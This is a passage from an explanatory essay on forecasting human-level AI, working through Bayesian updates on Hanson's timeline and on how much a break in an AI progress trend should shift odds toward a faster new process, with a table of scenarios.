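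Hanson forecast that human-level AI would take a century or more, and most of that time is still ahead. Suppose someone who accepts his forecast gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2040, while a rival gives it 80%. If it arrives by then, the odds shift against Hanson's view by a factor of 16 (80/5). If it doesn't, they shift in his favor by a factor of nearly 5 (95/20). His estimate that AI covers 5–10% of the distance to human level every 20 years also implies that it has covered only another 3.5–7% since 2012. That looks low given what language models can now do, but there is no agreed way to measure the whole distance.

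### How much should a trend break change the forecast?

Forecasters don't have to choose one class and reject the rest. They can give each a weight and change the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose someone starts with odds of 10 to 1 that AI is still following the old process, in which its pace varies about as much as computing's always has. The alternative is a new process with a faster pace. Then a trend breaks sharply upward. To update the odds, we multiply them by the ratio of the chances that each process gave to the break:

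new odds = old odds × (chance under the old process / chance under the new one)

If the break had a 5% chance under the old process and a 50% chance under the new one, odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the old process become 10 × 0.05/0.5, or 1 to 1. The probability of a new process rises from 9% to 50%. This result depends heavily on how often the old process produces such breaks.

| Chance of a break under the old process | New odds, old process to new | Probability of a new process |
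|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 5 | 83% |
| 5% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 30% | 6 to 1 | 14% |
| 50% | 10 to 1 | 9% |

There is no settled figure for this chance. The surveys of technological jumps described earlier suggest between 8% and 32% of trends contain a large jump, but they count sudden jumps over each trend's whole history, while the clearest recent change in AI is a steeper slope. Ordinary software can change slope too, as SAT solvers did in Grace's data. A forecaster who thinks a doubling of pace is common in ordinary software should use one of the lower rows.

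The number of trends people watch also matters. If they follow ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of breaking under the old process, the chance that at least one breaks is 40%. Under the new process it is almost 100%. Learning only that some measure has broken therefore leaves the odds at about 4 to 1 in favor of the old process. A break is much stronger evidence for the new process if the forecaster named the measure in advance.

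Several breaks are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. If the odds start at 10 to 1 for the old process, three independent breaks would move them to 100 to 1 against it. If the three measures always broke together, they would count as one, and the odds would be even. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that test overlapping skills, so their combined weight lies between these two cases.

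The starting odds still depend on the choice of reference class. A forecaster who relies mainly on computer science might start at 100 to 1 in favor of the old process, while one who gives more weight to economic transitions might start at 3 to 1. After the same break, using the original likelihoods of 5% and 50%, they would put the probability of a new process at 9% and 77%. A second independent break would raise those probabilities to 50% and 97%.
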